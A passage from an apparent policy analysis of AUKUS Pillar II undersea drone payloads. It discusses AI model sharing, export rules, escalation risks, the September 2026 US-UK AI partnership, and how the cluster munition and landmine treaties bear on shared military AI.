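The partners want payloads that work on all three countries' undersea drones. A payload is the equipment that does a vehicle's main job, such as a sonar, a jammer or a weapon. The planned missions include surveillance, strikes, hunting submarines, dealing with mines, and protecting seabed cables and pipelines.

*AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II*, by the researcher Gerald Mako for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, calls the payloads AI-enabled, though the ministers' statement does not. The description is probably right for many of them, because an undersea drone can't send much sonar data home while it is submerged and has to do some of the analysis itself.

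Slow underwater communication also limits what the partners can reuse from Upavon. Sound travels well under water but carries little data. At 1,000 bits a second, an illustrative rate for an acoustic link, the 20-megabyte detector that took 160 seconds to send by radio would take about 44 hours. Crews would have to update most models in port or when the drone surfaces, which is slower but leaves time to test each version properly.

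The project could also involve less sharing than the trials did. Britain could buy an American payload as a sealed box, plug it into a British drone and receive its detections without getting the model's weights. The three countries would only have to agree on the mounting, power supply and message format. This would be more useful to a navy than a successful experiment with exchanged weights, but it would leave Britain dependent on the United States for every update.

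Export rules may push the partners in that direction. As of December 2025, the exclusion list covered design methods and manufacturing know-how for parts used only in classified undersea payloads, so a finished payload could be easier to share than the knowledge needed to build or improve it. A commenter had warned the State Department that this part of the list would disrupt both pillars of AUKUS. The department replied that it needed to review such transfers to protect critical technologies. At the meeting where they announced the payloads, the ministers also promised to narrow the list.

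In mid-September 2026, Britain and the United States fired a torpedo from Excalibur, a 12-metre British undersea drone, in British waters. According to *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), it was the first time either country had launched a torpedo from an uncrewed undersea vessel. The United States and Australia had developed the torpedo together, so the firing shows that the three partners can combine their hardware. The announcement does not describe any role for AI in choosing the target or deciding to fire.

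### The risk of escalation

Mako supports the project but worries that it could start or worsen a crisis. An autonomous system in disputed waters might misread a signal or provoke a reaction from another vessel before people can intervene. The other side might not be able to tell whether the act was deliberate, accidental or caused by a software error.

He also sees risks inside the partnership. Engineers may update a payload's AI faster than testers can check it, and the three countries approve autonomous software differently. If they share data unevenly, their drones may react differently to the same situation. For example, an Australian drone and an American drone might meet the same unknown submarine. The American drone has data on that class and keeps its distance, while the Australian one follows it. The submarine's captain would see two allied vessels behaving differently and could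 reasonably wonder whether one was preparing to attack.

Mako recommends common rules on when a drone may act without human oversight, fast communication between governments after an incident, and tests with jammed links and ambiguous contacts. He would write these into the payload project now, which is sensible because the partners can still change the design. But his rapid channels would connect Canberra, London and Washington, and in a crisis they would also need to talk to the country on the other side. His proposal that Australia seek regional agreements on notification and incident reports partly addresses this.

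Some also argue that drones make escalation less likely. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because he thought it would kill too many people for the loss of an unmanned aircraft. A navy may likewise react more calmly to losing a drone than to losing a submarine with a hundred sailors aboard. But this applies only when a drone is attacked, and wouldn't help if a drone fired a torpedo by mistake.

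### The US–UK partnership of September 2026

On 22 September 2026 the British government announced it was starting work with the United States on an AI and autonomy partnership. Britain's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office will cooperate on systems that protect infrastructure, shipping lanes and airspace. The taskforce reports directly to the head of the British armed forces, according to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*.

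Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) noted that the British government had not yet published a timetable, a budget or a list of projects. The partnership therefore cannot be placed on the six-level scale. It might involve joint models like those at Upavon or little more than regular meetings. The government says the partnership will build on AUKUS, but it does not include Australia, so Britain and the United States may end up sharing some things that Australia does not get.

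The same month, the White House was asking American companies to withhold new models from Britain's civilian testers. Washington was promising closer cooperation with one part of the British government while limiting another's access to models, which suggests that a trust tier can apply to an institution as well as to a country.

The task force also runs the British competition for access to Ukraine's battlefield data. If it wants to offer the Americans a detector trained on Ukrainian footage, it should ask Kyiv first, because Britain and Ukraine agreed to share their results only if both consent.

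### Ethical interoperability

David Danks and Daniel Trusilo use the term "ethical interoperability" for a problem that remains even when two allies' systems connect perfectly. If the allies have different laws or different principles for military AI, one may be unable to use a system the other built.

Landmines and cluster munitions are a good test because the three nations' legal obligations clearly differ. Australia and Britain have joined the treaties that ban anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, and the United States has joined neither. Both treaties also forbid members to assist anyone else in using the banned weapons. The difference matters in practice because the United States supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024.

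Suppose Britain gives the United States a detector that recognises lorries. Months later, an American artillery unit uses it to aim cluster shells. Britain would have a good defence. It did not know of this use and had no say in it, and the cluster munitions treaty expressly allows members to take part in joint operations with countries that have not joined.

Now suppose a British engineer on a joint team like the one at Project Convergence retrains the detector during a battle to find infantry for that same artillery unit, knowing what the unit is about to fire. This looks much more like assistance, and the clause on joint operations is far less certain to protect it. The landmine treaty has no such clause, although Australia and Britain both declared when they joined that merely taking part in a joint operation would not break it. Of the things the partners did at Upavon, retraining a model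 in flight makes it hardest for one of them to separate itself from another's choice of weapon.

Britain could share the weights on the condition that they not be used with cluster munitions. It would have to rely on American officers to respect that condition, because the weights work the same way whatever ammunition the gun fires.

The problem also arises in the other direction. An American planning tool might recommend cluster shells for a target, which engineers can fix fairly easily by removing the option for British and Australian users. A national judgement hidden in the training data is harder to remove. American and Australian analysts will agree that a picture shows a lorry, but they may disagree about whether the lorry is a lawful target. If American analysts labelled the pictures "hostile" and "not hostile", the model has learned American rules, and an Australian user can't switch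 them off. The partners would do better to share models that name objects, and to let each country use its own software and officers to decide what may be attacked.

The treaties on cluster munitions and landmines have not yet caused an obvious conflict in the public AUKUS work. Upavon was a surveillance trial, and the later strikes were simulated. The American exclusion list bars licence-free trade in cluster munitions and anything specially designed for them. The landmine treaty does not cover naval mines, so it has little bearing on the undersea payloads.

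A disagreement about human control could matter more for those payloads. The British government says that AUKUS AI work ensures "context-appropriate meaningful human control". Mako thinks Australia still needs its own doctrine on when a person must intervene. If the three navies adopt different rules, a payload that fits every drone could still need a different setting for each navy. For example, it might have to wait for a person's approval on an Australian drone in a situation where it could fire from an American one.
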